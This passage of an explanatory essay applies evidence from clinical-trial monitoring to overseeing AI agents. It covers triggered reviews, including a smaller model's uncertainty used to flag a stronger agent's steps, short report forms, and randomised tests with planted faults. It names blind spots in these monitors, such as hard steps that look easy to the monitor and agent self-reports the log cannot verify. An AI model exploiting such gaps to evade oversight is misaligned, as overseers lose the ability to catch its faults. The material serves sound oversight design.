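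The visits cost over $2 million and uncovered problems for about 55 more participants than the lower rate would have, or roughly $37,000 per additional participant. Most of the problems involved consent, and nobody found any fraud. Wyman Engen and colleagues judged that the visits had limited value for the trial. Under the decision rule, the visits raised the chance of catching a fault, but the loss avoided was too small to justify their cost. They could be worthwhile in a trial where fraud was likely.

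Cochrane's 2021 review *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials* found only eight studies comparing ways to monitor trials. The two large studies of risk-based monitoring gave a combined risk ratio of 1.03 (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33), where 1 means no difference from extensive monitoring. Cochrane has moderate confidence in that result, but low or very low confidence in the results for most of the other approaches, including central checks that trigger visits.

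Regulators have moved in this direction anyway. ICH adopted the main part of its new guideline in January 2025, and the European Medicines Agency set it to take effect on 23 July that year (Kim and Livornese, 2025, *The ICH E6(R3) Guideline*). The guideline lets sponsors check samples of the data and tells them to consider changing the sample if earlier checks find problems. Sponsors can also analyse data centrally to decide which sites to visit, or in some cases instead of visiting.

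### Ask when there is a sign of trouble

Checking cases that show warning signs should find more faults than checking cases at random, if the signs are any good. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues tested this in three British cancer trials (*Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials*, 2018). The warning signs included missing forms and unusually high or low numbers of adverse events. The researchers matched 42 sites that had shown these signs with 42 similar sites that mostly hadn't, and sent monitors to both groups.

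The monitors found new major or critical problems at 88% of the triggered sites and 81% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Many of the problems were failures to ask patients for consent again after small changes to the list of side effects. Without those failures, the figures were 86% and 60%, a much clearer difference. A committee had recommended this comparison before anybody ran the analysis, so the disappointing first result didn't prompt it. But monitors typically checked 44 consent forms at triggered sites and 35 at the others, which may explain part of the gap.

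Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015) got a better result in *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits* by choosing sites with a statistical analysis of the trial's data. A senior monitor found problems at 11 of the 12 sites that the analysis had flagged, but at only two of nine comparison sites, even though local teams had picked those as potentially troublesome. This is promising but far from settled, because the study involved only 21 sites and one monitor. Cochrane's combined estimate from two studies of triggers also favours using triggers, with a risk ratio of 1.83, but the confidence interval runs from 0.51 to 6.55.

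*LEASH* (2026) describes AI agents' stated confidence as often highly unreliable, so its system uses a smaller model's uncertainty as the trigger instead. The smaller model follows a stronger agent's work and, every three steps, works out what it would do next. The system measures the smaller model's uncertainty and intervenes if it is above a level that only a tenth of reference steps exceed. This assumes that the two models tend to find the same steps hard, so the system could miss a hard step that looks easy to the smaller model.

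Simple events can also trigger a review. After a failed tool call or a material change to the plan, the workflow in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* has the agent review what it has changed. The agent also reviews its results before reporting if it has carried out a plan, made ten tool calls or worked for five minutes. The last two thresholds are adjustable, and a short task that went smoothly may need no review.

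Triggers miss faults that set off no warning, so an overseer should also check some untriggered tasks at random. These checks also help show whether the triggers find faults better than chance. Punishing workers only for failing to flag problems would encourage them to over-report, as the banks did.

### Keep the form short and ask what the log can't show

A long form can use up tokens that the task needs, as it did for Claude Haiku 4.5. Detailed requirements also produce faults that wouldn't otherwise exist. In the study by Brosteanu and colleagues, 180 of the 292 problems with consent concerned the date beside the patient's signature. Auditors found no evidence that any patient had entered a trial without knowing it.

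A shorter form gives the overseer less information, and the overseer may only learn later which question mattered. The work can also shift to someone else. Cochrane describes a study in which monitors checked selected data instead of all of it. This left errors in only about 1.5% more of the data than full checking did, but it made more work for the staff who managed the data.

The remaining questions should cover what the log doesn't record. For a coding agent, two good ones might be "What did you assume that the request didn't specify?" and "What have you not checked?" The agent can point to the relevant log entry for anything else.

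*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), which reports the user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, partly supports this approach. The display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster, but it raised their confidence more than their accuracy. In the decision rule, it would therefore reduce the effort of reading without raising the chance of catching a fault.

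An agent's answers to such questions are also hard to verify because the log doesn't contain them. An overseer can use them to decide where to investigate, but shouldn't treat them as proof that the work is sound.

### A test any organisation can run

Results vary so much between tasks and workers that an organisation should test its own reporting requirements. The simplest way is to assign tasks at random to three groups: one with the full requirement, one with a reduced requirement, such as two questions after the task, and one with no report. The overseer can use the log in all three groups.

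The organisation can have AI agents run the same task in all three ways, each in a fresh session. People carry habits from one task to the next, so it is usually better to assign whole teams or sites to one of the three. Brosteanu and colleagues randomised sites for this reason, and Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts in case officials heard about audits in neighbouring villages.

The organisation then plants known faults, ideally copies of ones that have happened before. Some should be in the finished work, such as a wrong total in a spreadsheet, to test whether the overseer catches them. Others should be obstacles during the task, such as a tool that fails without an error message, to test whether the worker reports them. Overseers can know that planted faults exist, but not where they are. Somebody has to keep a list of the planted faults and remove them all before the work reaches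 a customer or patient.

Planted faults measure detection but can't show how often real faults occur. To estimate that, independent reviewers should thoroughly check a random sample from each group without knowing which group it came from. The auditors in the trial-monitoring study had written instructions, usually worked in pairs and never saw the monitors' reports. An organisation could also test its reviewers on a few tasks with known answers, much as Olken calibrated the engineers' measurements with test roads.

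*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* recommends measuring detection, intervention quality, time, mental workload and how well people recover from the problem. The organisation should also measure the task success rate, the time or computing the worker uses, and the number of false alarms.

The table below shows possible results for the coding agent in the earlier example, again with invented figures. The last two columns apply the decision rule, assuming the full report costs $1 to read and the reduced one costs $0.50.

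| Reporting | Tasks completed | Planted faults caught | Net value per average task | Net value per high-risk task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, during the work | 75% | 70% | −$2.00 | +$4.00 |
| Reduced, afterwards | 79% | 60% | +$1.50 | +$6.00 |
| None, log only | 80% | 30% | $0 | $0 |

The full report catches the most faults, but the reduced report is the better choice for both kinds of task. Comparing only full reporting with no reporting would not have shown this.

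Small tests can easily mislead. An organisation needs about 1,100 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level. It needs only about 95 planted faults per group to detect a rise in the share caught from 40% to 60%. Running the same tasks in every group reduces these numbers, which is a big advantage when testing AI agents. A small organisation may learn quickly whether reporting helps it catch faults but remain unsure whether reporting lowers the success rate by 1 percentage point or 8. It should then apply the decision rule with both figures and see whether the answer changes.

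The organisation should repeat the test whenever it changes the model, the form or many of its staff. The same form can affect two models very differently, so last year's result may not apply to this year's agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements only when an agent's measured performance supports it. By the same reasoning, a new agent should start with closer checks, even if the organisation had relaxed them for its predecessor.
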